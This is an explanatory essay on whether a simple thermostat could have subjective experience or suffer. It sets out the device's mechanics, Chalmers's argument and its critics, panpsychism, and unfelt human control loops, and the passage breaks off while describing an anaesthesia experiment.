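# Could a thermostat feel anything? How theories of consciousness judge simple control systems

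## What a thermostat does, and what it would mean for it to feel something

A thermostat keeps a temperature close to a chosen value, usually by switching a heater or a cooler on and off. It senses its surroundings, compares them with a target and acts on the difference. Animals do this too, but at least some of them also feel the cold as unpleasant and the warmth as a relief. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat feels anything of the kind. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless asked what it is like to be a thermostat.

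A thermostat makes a good test case because an engineer can write down everything it does on a single page. Disputes about whether a crab or a fish feels pain tend to become disputes about what goes on in its nervous system. With a thermostat, any disagreement has to be about experience and what it requires.

### The mechanism

An old-fashioned wall thermostat controls a heater with a bimetallic strip and no computer. The strip is two thin layers of different metals, bonded face to face and wound into a coil. One metal expands more than the other as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. The inner end of the coil sits on a post that the user can turn with a lever. The free outer end carries an electrical contact. As the room cools, this end swings towards a second, fixed contact. When the two touch, current flows and the heater starts. As the room warms, the free end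 swings back, the contacts separate and the heater stops.

The lever rotates the whole coil, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet. In this device, the set point (the value that a control system is built to hold) is just the angle to which the lever turns the coil. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with the set point only in the sense that the width of the gap between the contacts varies with the difference between the two temperatures. No component subtracts 19.3 from a stored value of 20.

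If a thermostat had a single switching temperature of 20 °C, every draught in a room near 20 °C would turn the heater on or off, a fault engineers call chattering. *Relay Control*, a teaching page on laboratory temperature controllers, gives a standard remedy, which is to switch only once the temperature has moved past the set point by a fixed amount. In the wall thermostat, a small magnet produces this delay. It snaps the moving contact shut over the last part of the gap and holds it there until the coil pulls hard enough to free it, so the contacts open at a higher temperature than the one at which they closed. Engineers call this difference hysteresis. According to IEEE's *Bang-bang Control*, the width of the band between the two temperatures is a compromise, since a wide band prevents chattering but lets the room drift further from the target.

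Suppose that the set point is 20 °C and the margin is half a degree on either side. Write *T* for the measured temperature and *s* for the state of the switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The rule in *Relay Control* then comes to this:

| Zone | Measured temperature | New state of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | *T* at or below 19.5 °C | *s* = 1 |
| Middle | *T* between 19.5 and 20.5 °C | *s* = whatever it was before |
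| Warm | *T* at or above 20.5 °C | *s* = 0 |

The room starts at 19.2 °C with the heater on. The temperature climbs through 20.0, and the heater stays on because it was already on. At 20.5 the thermostat's contacts open and the heater turns off. The room cools through 20.0 again, but now the heater stays off. At 19.5 the contacts close, the heater turns on, and the cycle repeats.

### One bit of memory

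The room passed through 20.0 °C twice that morning, once with the heater on and once with it off, so what the device does depends on its own previous state as well as the present temperature. Dennis Bernstein used the same example in Fahrenheit when he answered a student's question about hysteresis in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007). With the dial at 70, the furnace comes on at 68 and goes off at 72, and at 70 it may be on or off. He traced this to the existence of two stable resting states for the same input. He also warned against defining hysteresis as memory, because every dynamic system has memory of some sort. The position of a mass on a damped spring also depends on its recent past, but the difference between its outward and return paths disappears if one pushes it slowly enough. By contrast, the position of a thermostat's contacts depends on earlier temperatures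 however slowly the room warms or cools.

The switch has two possible states, so it stores one bit. While the temperature is between the two thresholds, that bit records which one the room reached last. *Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) describes the general form of such an element, which physicists call a hysteron. It has an upper and a lower threshold, and between them its state depends on history. Hard disks store data in magnetic hysterons, which can keep their bit indefinitely once the magnetic field is gone. The thermostat's bit is less durable because it carries information about the past only while the room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Outside that band, the temperature alone determines the state.

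The word "memory" has mental associations, but gears and fibres can have memory too. Keim and colleagues find a memory in the slack between two gears, where the contact between the teeth preserves the direction of the last turn. In *Fluidic hysterons and memory in flow networks*, Rajput and Pahlavan (2026) produced a hysteron from a single elastic fibre anchored in a tiny channel of liquid. The flow bends the fibre, and the bent fibre alters the flow. Anyone who treats one bit of stored history as evidence that a thermostat has experience should treat it as evidence that the fibre and the gears do too.

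### Where the loop closes, and what is inside it

A feedback loop is a causal circle in which a system's output changes its own later input. For the thermostat the circle runs from the switch to the heater, from the heater to the air in the room, from the air to the bimetallic strip, and from the strip back to the switch. Most of this lies outside the box on the wall. On a workbench the same box still clicks at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, but nothing it does affects the temperature it meets next. (The magnet makes a much smaller circle inside the box, since its pull strengthens as the contact approaches. That circle produces the snap; it regulates nothing.)

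The switch alone has a sensor and a bit of memory but does not regulate anything. The switch, heater and room together do regulate temperature, but then the thing that might feel something is mostly air. If a theory uses feedback as a criterion for consciousness, its verdict could therefore depend on which of the two we mean by "thermostat".

*System, Subsystem, Hive* (Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman, 2016) calls this sort of difficulty the boundary problem. It concerns theories that try to measure how conscious a system is from the structure of its activity. Without further constraints, a measure that counts a system as conscious will also count some of its parts, the same system with irrelevant extras attached, and collections of such systems. For example, a measure that counts the thermostat might also count the thermostat plus the sofa, or all the thermostats in the street taken together.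 The paper concludes that a workable measure must rest on properties that a system has in itself, regardless of where an observer draws its boundaries. Few people have worked on the problem. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* reports that database searches in March 2023 found 92 papers on the "binding problem" (roughly, how separate features come together in one experience) and only five on the boundary problem, three of them relevant.

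There is no convention for whether the word "thermostat" includes the heater and the room. In this report, "the thermostat" means only the box on the wall, with its strip, magnet and contacts. The box, the heater and the room together are called "the loop".

Many control systems are more sophisticated than a bimetallic thermostat. A digital controller of the common PID type (for proportional, integral and derivative) calculates the error signal, the difference between the set point and the measured value, as a number, and can set the heater to any power between nothing and full. As Åström and Hägglund (2019) describe it, the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term takes account of past errors, and the derivative term anticipates future errors by extending the current trend in a straight line. If the room is 0.8 °C too cold and the error is shrinking by 0.1 °C a minute,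 the projected error in five minutes is 0.3 °C, so the controller starts reducing the heat early. It keeps a running total of past errors, whereas the bimetallic thermostat keeps only one bit. It also makes a forecast of a sort, though this takes just one multiplication and one addition. Åström and Hägglund guess that billions of control loops are installed each year, so if such loops could suffer, the number of sufferers would be very large.

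### Experience, sentience and suffering

A system has subjective experience, or is conscious, if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that system. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes this sense of "conscious" as widely accepted. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, illustrates it with a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics describes how both move, but only the child experiences anything, such as colours, smells and the feeling of running.

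Birch concedes that "what it's like" is hardly a definition, since it relies on the listener to recognize what it points to. He keeps it because every richer definition he considers adds an assumption that part of the field rejects, such as that experience is non-physical. The phrase is also useful for unusual cases because it does not require intelligence, reflection or a lasting self. Nobody can therefore dismiss the thermostat just because it cannot think.

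Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Birch uses "sentience" narrowly, to mean the capacity for experiences with valence. Suffering here means any experience with negative valence, so it includes more than pain. Birch mentions people with sepsis who report a sense of impending doom that has no location in the body, which counts as suffering. A thermostat has no detectors of bodily damage, so it is hard to imagine it feeling pain as humans do, but that does not by itself rule out suffering in the wider sense.

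Experience and valence can also come apart, at least in thought. Birch cites a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets had a contentless raw feeling, something like static on a television screen. A creature with only that would be conscious, and yet nothing would be good or bad for it. Two questions therefore stand between a thermostat and suffering: whether it has any experience, and whether any of that experience is bad. In probabilities:

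P(suffers) = P(has experience) × P(some of it is bad, given experience)

Suffering is by definition a kind of experience, so the formula is exact. It is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things are both true. Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that someone gives a thermostat a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any experience, and a 1 in 10 chance that some of it is bad if it has any. The chance that it suffers is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought any experience a thermostat had would have to include something unpleasant would replace the 0.1 with 1 and get 1 in 1,000.

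The last term of the formula is the probability that the thermostat has bad experiences, supposing that it has experiences at all. If it does, some theory of consciousness broad enough to include thermostats is probably correct, and the estimate should depend on what that theory implies about valence. The implausibility of a thermostat having experiences already lowers P(has experience), so counting it again in the last term would make the answer too low.

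### Credence without a test

Such numbers are credences, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that thermostats have experience should treat that claim much like the claim that a ball drawn blind from a bag of 1,000 will be the single red one. The credence does not imply that one thermostat in every thousand has experience, since identical thermostats presumably all have it or all lack it. Nobody can check the claim about thermostats by looking, as they could with the ball, and there is no set of devices with known answers to test an estimate against.

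Researchers test theories of consciousness on people because people can report their experiences. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* treats verbal report as the best available measure because it helps distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. People can respond to a stimulus without words whether or not they are conscious of it, but they can describe it only when they are. Using reports this way rests on an assumption that *The measurement of consciousness* makes explicit. It calls the normally functioning adult human brain a "platinum standard" system, meaning one that researchers assume is associated with consciousness so that their work can begin. On that account, no other system can currently be assumed conscious with the same confidence.

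Theories fitted to the same human evidence disagree about cases outside that standard. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* gives the example of fish. Fish have no cortex, so they cannot feel pain if consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, but perhaps they can if local recurrent processing (signals passing back and forth within a region) is enough. Nobody can observe a fish's experience directly to settle which theory is right. A thermostat is even harder to judge, because it gives no reports and lacks the kinship with humans and the similar behaviour that make people willing to guess about fish.

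In *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, Chopra proposes that we should be no more confident in a claim about machine consciousness than the underlying model's performance on humans justifies. This is sensible, but a model can predict human reports very well without showing which human features a system made of brass and steel would need to feel anything. Healthy waking people have living cells, a metabolism, a great deal of recurrent processing and the ability to report all at the same time, so studying them doesn't settle which of these are necessary.

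One answer is functionalism, which holds that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes withdrawal, distress and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant roles are computations. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that deriving indicators of consciousness from human neuroscience and looking for them in machines depends on computational functionalism. It contrasts this view with biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to non-computational features of living organisms and would rule out present AI systems.

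A biological naturalist can rule out the thermostat for the same reason, without examining its circuit. A functionalist cannot rule it out for being made of brass and steel, and has to argue from its update rule that three zones, one stored bit and a switch are too little, or the wrong kind of thing, to fill the role of an experience.

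## Chalmers's argument that experience might reach down to thermostats

A functionalist who wants to exclude the thermostat has to name something that conscious animals do and thermostats don't. Chalmers argues that there is no obvious candidate. He makes one version of this argument in a reply to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had proposed small artificial neural networks as models of consciousness. Lloyd's example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In *Consciousness: A connectionist manifesto*, Lloyd judges such a model by how closely the network's content, once someone has interpreted it, matches the content of human experience.

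In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers replies that a thermostat does well by this standard. One can read its state as representing the temperature, and it captures the most important distinction in that domain, between hot and cold. It lacks superposition, the storage of several pieces of information across the same units, which mattered a great deal to Lloyd, but Chalmers doubts that the simplest experiences need it. He imagines a traumatized creature that has lost every sensory distinction except hot and cold. Such a creature would still have experience, though of a very poor kind.

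### The argument in steps

Chalmers then looks for a test that would let in the clear cases of consciousness and keep the thermostat out. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The ability to report an experience is too strong a test, because dogs and cats seem to have experiences and cannot report them.
2. The ability to think about an experience is also too strong. People seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about it, and a dog may see things without having any concept of seeing.
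3. "Enough complexity" does not name a specific property. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If consciousness requires complexity, that must also be because complexity makes some further function possible, and nobody has pinned down which.
4. In human colour vision, what seems essential is that the brain makes certain discriminations and makes the results available to the whole system for controlling behaviour.
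5. Very simple systems can do this too. A thermostat discriminates cold from warm and switches the heater accordingly.
6. It is therefore "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

Chalmers argues only that thermostats might have experiences, not that they do. Nor does he claim that discrimination and control explain why anything has experiences. He spends most of the commentary arguing that models like Lloyd's explain how a system discriminates and acts but leave the existence of experience as puzzling as before. He thinks a more complicated model would have the same defect.

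Step 4 is the most open to dispute. A person's discrimination between red and green can affect speech, memory, reaching and planning, while the position of the strip in a wall thermostat affects only one pair of contacts. One could say that the information is available to the whole system, since there is nothing else in the thermostat for it to affect, or equally that "available to the whole system" means nothing unless there are several processes to share the information. Chalmers's examples do not settle which reading is right, because dogs, cats and people all have several processes that share the information.

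Step 3 also leaves room for a reply. In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind distinguishes two things people might mean when they dismiss the thermostat as too simple. They might mean that complexity itself matters, but then a Rube Goldberg machine should matter more than a plain one, which is hard to believe. Or they might mean that some particular property matters and only complex systems can have it. The post is about moral status, but the distinction also applies to experience. On the second, more sensible reading, the thermostat may well lack the property, but someone still has to say what that property is and why it matters.

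Chalmers thinks that anyone who calls it crazy to suggest that a thermostat might have experiences should explain what it lacks. Critics can't yet do this, which is a fair objection to those who claim certainty. But a person can reasonably believe that some necessary property is missing without knowing which one. Learning, a self-model and the sharing of information among many processes are all plausible candidates, and a bimetallic thermostat has none of them. It could have experiences only if every such candidate turned out to be unnecessary.

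### Information with two aspects

Chalmers gives the argument in chapter 8 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and, more briefly, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Both versions rest on his view that experience is a basic feature of the world, as mass and charge are, and that laws of nature connect it to physical processes. He proposes that these laws apply to information.

For Chalmers, an information space is a set of possible states together with the similarities and differences between them. A physical object realizes such a space when differences between its states lead to different effects further along some causal path. Chalmers uses a light switch as an example. The switch can sit at infinitely many angles, but the lamp is either on or off, so the switch has two states relative to the lamp. A dimmer has a continuous range of states. The contacts of a wall thermostat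 can likewise be any distance apart, but the heater responds only to whether they touch, so the thermostat has two information states relative to the heater.

Experiences form information spaces too. The colours we see vary along three dimensions, and people can say which of two shades is lighter or match one shade to another. For these judgements to depend on the colours people see, the visual system must carry differences with the same three-dimensional structure. Chalmers generalizes from such cases to the double-aspect principle that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Every experience realizes an information state that the brain also realizes physically, and at least some physically realized information states are also realized as experiences.

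The principle's implications for thermostats depend on the words "at least some". If it applies to all information, thermostats have experience, and so does anything else in which causes have effects, but if it applies only to some, they may or may not. Chalmers considers several possible restrictions, such as requiring the system to amplify the information so that it makes a large difference later on, or counting only certain kinds of active causation. He suspects that there probably is a restriction and that thermostats might meet it anyway.

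Chalmers's most interesting support for the principle comes from asking why people say they are conscious. When someone sees red, the parts of the brain that produce speech have access only to a position in colour space, not to wavelengths or firing rates. A system in that situation could tell its states apart without being able to say how, and would naturally describe them as differing in some basic "quality". Chalmers suggests that if information explains these judgements, it may also underlie the experiences they are about. This supports linking information to experience in systems where later processes use the information to form judgements. A thermostat has no such processes, so the argument gives little support to extending the principle to thermostats.

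If the principle does apply to all information, the thermostat in the book would have a different simple experience in each of its three states: heating, cooling and doing nothing. (The wall thermostat described earlier has no cooler, so it would have two such experiences.) Chalmers compares these experiences to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, then withdraws the comparison because even a plain grey visual field has far too much structure. He imagines something more like a "flash" of experience, without thought or concepts.

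Chalmers also answers several reasons people give for finding this absurd. One is that a thermostat seems to have no place for experience, but nobody would find experience by looking around inside a brain either. Another is that we understand thermostats completely without mentioning experience, but he thinks the same would be true of brains once we understood them. A third is that one can build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in, but parents do the same when they produce a child. These answers work only for someone who agrees that experience is something beyond what a system does. A functionalist expects a full account of the brain's workings to reveal what makes it conscious, and can expect a full account of the thermostat to show that it lacks that feature.

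### Where experience would stop

In the best-known part of his case, Chalmers moves down a scale of complexity. People are conscious, and it seems unreasonable to doubt that dogs and mice are. Mice make many perceptual distinctions, and it is natural to suppose that each has a counterpart in their experience. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer. If experience vanished somewhere in this series while perception continued, either it would drop abruptly from rich to none, or some creatures would have experience far poorer than their perception. Chalmers finds it more natural that experience becomes simpler along with perception until both are as simple as they can be, and a thermostat has about the simplest perception possible.

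He adds that it would be odd for a system with *n* elements to lack experience and one with *n* + 1 elements to have it, and odd for a fundamental property of nature to appear only late in the history of the universe, and then only in a few complicated objects. The second point has no force for someone who thinks experience is not fundamental, since other non-fundamental properties, such as digestion, also appeared late and only in some complicated objects.

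The worry about *n* and *n* + 1 resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites or paradox of the heap. Applied to experience, it would go as follows:

1. A system with as many elements as a human brain can have experience.
2. Removing one element never turns a system with experience into a system without it.
3. Therefore a system with one element can have experience.

The same reasoning would show that a man with one hair has a full head of hair. That conclusion is false, so the reasoning must be flawed, even though nobody can identify a single hair whose loss makes a man bald. The usual explanation is that "bald" is vague. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for those in between there is no fact about whether they are bald. A gradual scale can therefore connect things that have a property to things that completely lack it.

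Chalmers anticipates this reply. He argues that baldness can be indeterminate because it depends partly on how we use a word, but it is much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system is conscious. If he is right, experience must begin at an exact point, unless even the simplest systems have it. He thinks any particular starting point looks arbitrary, but he does not claim to prove that the simplest systems have experience.

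In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) takes the other side. He sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or some cases are indeterminate. He assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary physical or functional features of the brain, and observes that nearly all the candidate features come in degrees. On one family of theories, for example, information becomes conscious when enough of the brain can use it, but none of these theories gives a reason to expect an exact figure for how much is enough.

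If a sharp line separates conscious systems from nonconscious ones, the jump in experience at that line is either large or small. If it is large, many other things should change at the same moment, as when water freezes. Schwitzgebel finds no such general break in falling asleep, in anaesthesia, in infant development or across the animal kingdom. If the jump is small, the first conscious creature has only a speck of experience. But a lizard or a snail has quite detailed senses, so it would be strange for it to have only a speck. Anyone looking for the minimum then has to consider much simpler systems, such as Chalmers's thermostat.

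So the two philosophers agree that if experience has a sharp beginning and a smallest possible amount, simple devices are the natural place to look for it. If its beginning is vague, the scale gives no reason to put the thermostat on the conscious side. When Schwitzgebel illustrates the vague option, he places sea sponges, which are much more complex than thermostats, with elementary particles among the clearly non-conscious things, and suggests jellyfish as a possible grey area.

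Many people find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine. They say that even faint experience is still experience, just as a dim light is still on. Schwitzgebel answers that to imagine what a borderline state is like, one has to imagine a state that there is definitely something it is like to be in, and that state is no longer borderline. David Papineau makes a related point in his review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that a thing either has the vital force or lacks it, so nothing could be half alive. Biologists gave up the vital force, and viruses now count as borderline cases of life. Papineau suspects that people demand a sharp line around consciousness for a similar reason, because they think of it as some extra non-physical stuff.

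Chalmers does believe that experience is something extra, so neither reply will move him much. But he offers a way to avoid his own conclusion. Perhaps thermostats have only "protophenomenal" properties, more basic properties that make up experience. Experience could then fade in gradually after all, and the thermostat would have some of the ingredients without having any experience.

The steps on the scale are also unequal. A dog and a mouse differ in how much they perceive and remember, but their brains are built on the same plan. Going from a slug to a thermostat removes neurons, learning, a body to look after and nearly all of the behaviour. We should therefore be less confident that experience continues across that step than across the one from dog to mouse.

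### Information for whom?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* (2017), objects to putting brains and thermostats on the same scale. They supposedly share information in the sense of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which concerns how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Brette argues that this kind of information exists for an outside observer. An engineer who knows how the thermostat is wired can infer something about the room from the state of the switch, but the thermostat has no access to the room apart from that state. If its temperature sensor were replaced with a different sensor or a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way. Brette concludes that the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature.

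Brette continues this argument in a companion post, *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, about a mathematical theory related to Chalmers's view. He argues that a photodiode's state reduces uncertainty about the light only for someone who already had a range of possibilities in mind, and he asks what prior knowledge a photodiode could have.

Brette's sensor swap is a good argument against the claim that a thermostat feels cold, but it shows less than he wants because it doesn't rule out some simpler experience that isn't about anything. Chalmers explicitly sets aside what information is about. For him, the thermostat realizes information because its states have different effects, whatever caused them. One reader of Brette's post, Sam N, points out that an electric current injected into the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light. The person is wrong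 about the outside world but still has an experience. Similarly, a thermostat with a random sensor would lose its connection with temperature but still have two states with different effects.

But an observer still has to choose which causal path to consider, and that choice determines which differences count. If the path ends at the heater, the wall thermostat has two states, but if it ends at the time when the heater will next come on, the exact width of the gap matters and the same device has a continuous range of states. Chalmers admits that one can usually find many slightly different information spaces in the same object, and that it would be uncomfortable to assign each its own experience. In a brain, this would mean many near-copies of oneself, which he finds harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

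The same difficulty affects his contrast between thermostats and rocks. A rock contains information, since it expands and contracts with the temperature, but Chalmers would not quite call the rock itself conscious. He says that a thermostat has one "canonical" information space, the one it has as an information-processing device, and that a rock has none. But a thermostat's bimetallic strip also just expands and contracts. It is an information-processing device because somebody wired it to a heater and uses it to control a room's temperature. It would be surprising if the presence of experience depended on our purposes, so the view needs a way to identify the right information space without referring to them.

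Brette's second argument concerns time. In the television series *Bewitched*, Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, then carries on without noticing. The frozen people experience nothing. Brette infers that a thing in a fixed state has no experience, because time has stopped for it. Chalmers also wonders whether a thermostat in a constant state could have experience, and leaves the question open. If only the switch matters, Brette's argument would rule out experience in a wall thermostat between clicks. But the strip keeps bending as the room warms and cools. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have experience.

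He also tries to work out what a thermostat's world would contain if it had one. A tiny scientist inside the device would observe a signal with two values. Since the signal triggers the heating automatically, the signal and the action would always match, and the scientist would observe one thing switching on and off. To notice that the switching was regular, the scientist would need a memory of earlier cycles, which the thermostat's single bit can't store.

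### Panpsychism and mere aggregates

Chalmers somewhat reluctantly allows that the unrestricted view is a form of panpsychism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines this as the view that mentality is fundamental and found throughout the natural world. Most panpsychists don't think panpsychism implies that thermostats have experiences.

The version of panpsychism now common among philosophers attributes consciousness to the smallest things. Philip Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, defines panpsychism as the view that fundamental physical entities are conscious, and calls it highly probable. On this view, an object built from conscious entities need not have experiences of its own. Few would say that a crowd has an experience in addition to those of the people in it. According to a critical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True,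 *A BBC show on panpsychism once again shows that there's no "there" there* (2020), Goff and the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch say that tables and chairs have conscious constituents but are not themselves conscious. A panpsychist can likewise treat a thermostat as a mere aggregate of brass, steel and plastic, with no experience of its own.

Brains can't be mere aggregates, because we have experiences. Panpsychists therefore have to explain how many small subjects make up one large one, which is called the combination problem. *Combination for Panpsychists* traces the problem to William James and its name to William Seager in 1995. The problem is serious because it seems possible to imagine every particle in a brain having its own speck of experience without anyone experiencing the whole. Goff answers that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", joins small subjects into a larger one. As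 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* points out, being close or working together doesn't seem to be enough, since one can imagine particles related in those ways without any larger subject. The critic at Why Evolution Is True complains that panpsychists never say why the bits of a brain combine when the bits of a table don't.

Different ways of filling this gap give different answers about the thermostat. If atoms bond whenever they form a solid piece of metal, the strip is a subject, but so is a spoon, and the thermostat's sensing and switching are irrelevant. If bonding depends on what the parts do together, the sensing and switching might matter, but then we need to know which functions are enough, which is the question panpsychism was supposed to make unnecessary.

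Tye's theory has this second form. As Papineau describes it, all elementary particles have a basic, contentless kind of consciousness, which passes to a larger system only when that system has representations "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Rocks and trees have no such representations. A thermostat's strip does guide an action of sorts, but the device doesn't deliberate, so it probably doesn't qualify either. Papineau objects that whether a representation is poised is also vague, so Tye still faces the borderline cases that led him to panpsychism.

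A panpsychist could avoid choosing by saying that every collection of particles is a subject. The thermostat would then be a subject, but so would every arbitrary collection that includes it, which is the boundary problem at its most extreme. Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in a person's body would belong to around 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists will want to be more selective. Brette suggests that the parts of a subject must at least interact, which would exclude his example of a piece of his finger together with two coins in a fountain in Rome. Thermostats and mousetraps both meet this minimum because their parts interact.

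How likely a thermostat is to be a subject therefore depends on more than how likely panpsychism is:

P(subject) = P(panpsychism) × P(subject, given panpsychism) + P(no panpsychism) × P(subject, given no panpsychism)

To find the second factor, one has to divide one's credence among the rules for when things combine. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| If panpsychism is true, what counts as a subject? | Credence in this rule | Chance that the thermostat qualifies | Product |
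|---|---|---|---|
| Every collection of particles | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Every device that processes information | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Only special arrangements, such as brains | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.051 |

If someone with these credences gives panpsychism a 10% chance, it contributes 0.1 × 0.051 = 0.0051, or about 1 in 200, to their probability that a thermostat is a subject. If they also give a thermostat a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a subject when panpsychism is false, that adds 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009, which hardly changes the total. Even someone who is 90% confident in panpsychism gets only about 4.6%.

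Nearly all of this comes from the two permissive rules, which together have a credence of 0.05. If that credence falls to 0.005 and the difference goes to special arrangements, the chance that a thermostat feels anything, given panpsychism, drops from 0.051 to about 0.006. For someone with 10% credence in panpsychism, the view then adds about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700, to the overall chance.

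## Control loops in the human body that run without being felt

The human body contains many control loops more elaborate than a wall thermostat, and people can tell researchers that they feel nothing of most of them. Birch observes that he doesn't feel his pituitary gland release hormones, or the tiny adjustments of his grip as he holds a cup. If sensing, comparing and acting were enough to produce experience, it would be odd for so much of this activity to go unnoticed in us. This is the main empirical reason for doubting that a thermostat feels anything.

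### Three reflexes

When someone stands up, gravity draws half a litre or more of blood into the lower body, and the pressure in the arteries of the neck falls. Nerve endings in the walls of those arteries and of the aorta respond to stretch, so they fire less often. Their signals go to the lower brainstem, which speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, and the pressure recovers within seconds. Like the bimetallic thermostat, this reflex compares the pressure with a target without storing the target as a number. The target depends on how strongly the brainstem responds to a given rate of firing, and it can shift. In people with long-standing high blood pressure, the reflex holds pressure at the higher value. People sometimes notice a pounding heart, or feel dizzy if the correction comes too late, but these sensations come from the heartbeat and the low pressure. Nobody reports feeling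 the comparison itself, and most people with high blood pressure learn that they have it from a cuff measurement.

A similar loop regulates how much light enters the eye. When light reaches the retina, cells there signal the midbrain, which drives the muscle that narrows the pupil. The loop has no fixed target brightness, because the response depends on the light to which the eye has adapted. If an examiner aims a thin beam at the edge of the pupil, the pupil narrows until it blocks the beam, then widens and lets the beam back in, repeating the cycle about once a second, much as a thermostat cycles a heater. People don't feel their pupils move and need a mirror to see it. They do see the light, but the loop does not seem to depend on that experience, since people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex usually have pupils that still narrow in bright light, even though they report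 seeing nothing.

The withdrawal reflex survives even when an injury cuts the spinal cord off from the brain. Doctors call an injury complete when the patient has no feeling or voluntary movement at the lowest level of the cord. Reflexes below the injury usually disappear at first and return over the following weeks. A pinprick to the sole can then make the leg pull up. Receptors in the skin detect the prick, and cells in the cord add up the incoming signals. If the total passes a threshold, these cells contract the muscles that bend the leg and relax the ones that straighten it. Moving the foot away ends the stimulus, which closes the loop, although this loop has a threshold rather than a set point. The patient may see the leg move but reports no pain. Detecting damage is also distinct from feeling pain in uninjured people. Because "complete" is a clinical judgement, it doesn't always mean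 that the cord is fully cut off from the brain. Brain imaging has shown signals from the feet reaching the cortex in some patients with this diagnosis, even though they felt nothing in their feet.

### Two ways of keeping warm

Temperature control is the body's closest counterpart to a thermostat. *Temperature Monitoring and Perioperative Thermoregulation* (Sessler, 2008) describes the main controller as the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It combines signals from the skin, the deep tissues, the spinal cord and the brain itself, and compares the result with a separate threshold for each response. People sweat above one core temperature. The vessels that carry blood to the skin of the fingers and toes narrow a few tenths of a degree lower, and shivering starts about a degree below that.

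The body neither sweats nor narrows its blood vessels within a temperature range that is normally only 0.2 to 0.4 °C wide. This range resembles the gap between a thermostat's two switching temperatures, except that a thermostat may still be heating in that gap. Sessler calls the simple set-point model of the body inadequate. In that model, the temperature of the hypothalamus switches every response on or off together, whereas the real responses start at different temperatures and depend on signals from nearly everywhere in the body.

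These responses are automatic. People can feel sweat on their skin or their muscles shaking, but not the comparison that triggered the sweating or shivering. They also regulate their temperature by putting on a coat or turning up the heating because they feel cold. Sessler considers behaviour the most powerful response and says it requires a conscious perception of body temperature.

The automatic and felt systems depend on skin temperature to different degrees. It supplies about half of the input to behaviour but only 10 to 20% of the input to the automatic responses. According to Sessler, people can detect forehead warming of as little as 0.003 °C but sense changes in their core temperature poorly. In principle, someone with warm skin and a cool core could feel comfortable while the blood vessels in their fingers narrowed to save heat.

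Fever shows that the two systems are nevertheless connected. An infection raises the temperature that the body defends, so a person at 38 °C may shiver and feel cold until they reach the new target. Sessler warns that cooling feverish patients often causes intense discomfort. The discomfort at least roughly follows the distance from the target, so it is something like a felt error signal. The brainstem also adjusts breathing to control carbon dioxide in the blood, and nobody notices until the level climbs too high, when the urge to breathe becomes extremely unpleasant. A theory of consciousness has to explain why people feel these errors but not the ones in the blood-pressure reflex. Feedback alone can't explain the difference, because all of these systems use it.

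The thermostat resembles both systems. It switches on a heater, much as a cold person turns up the dial, so its output belongs with the felt, behavioural side. But similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar feelings. Sessler himself points out that reptiles, fish and even bacteria move to places with a suitable temperature, and that one investigator trained a goldfish to control its water temperature by pushing a button. If all such behaviour required conscious perception, bacteria would be conscious. The requirement is believable for people, who can say that they turned up the heating because they were cold, but Sessler offers no evidence that it holds more widely.

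### Temperature control under anaesthesia

General anaesthesia lets researchers test whether the automatic system still works in an unconscious person. *Propofol Linearly Reduces the Vasoconstriction and Shivering Thresholds* describes an experiment on five healthy men, each tested on four days in random order. They received no drug on one day and the anaesthetic propofol on the other three, at target blood concentrations of 2, 4 and 8 micrograms per millilitre. They were typically mildly sedated at the lowest dose, deeply sedated at the middle one and fully anaesthetized at the highest.

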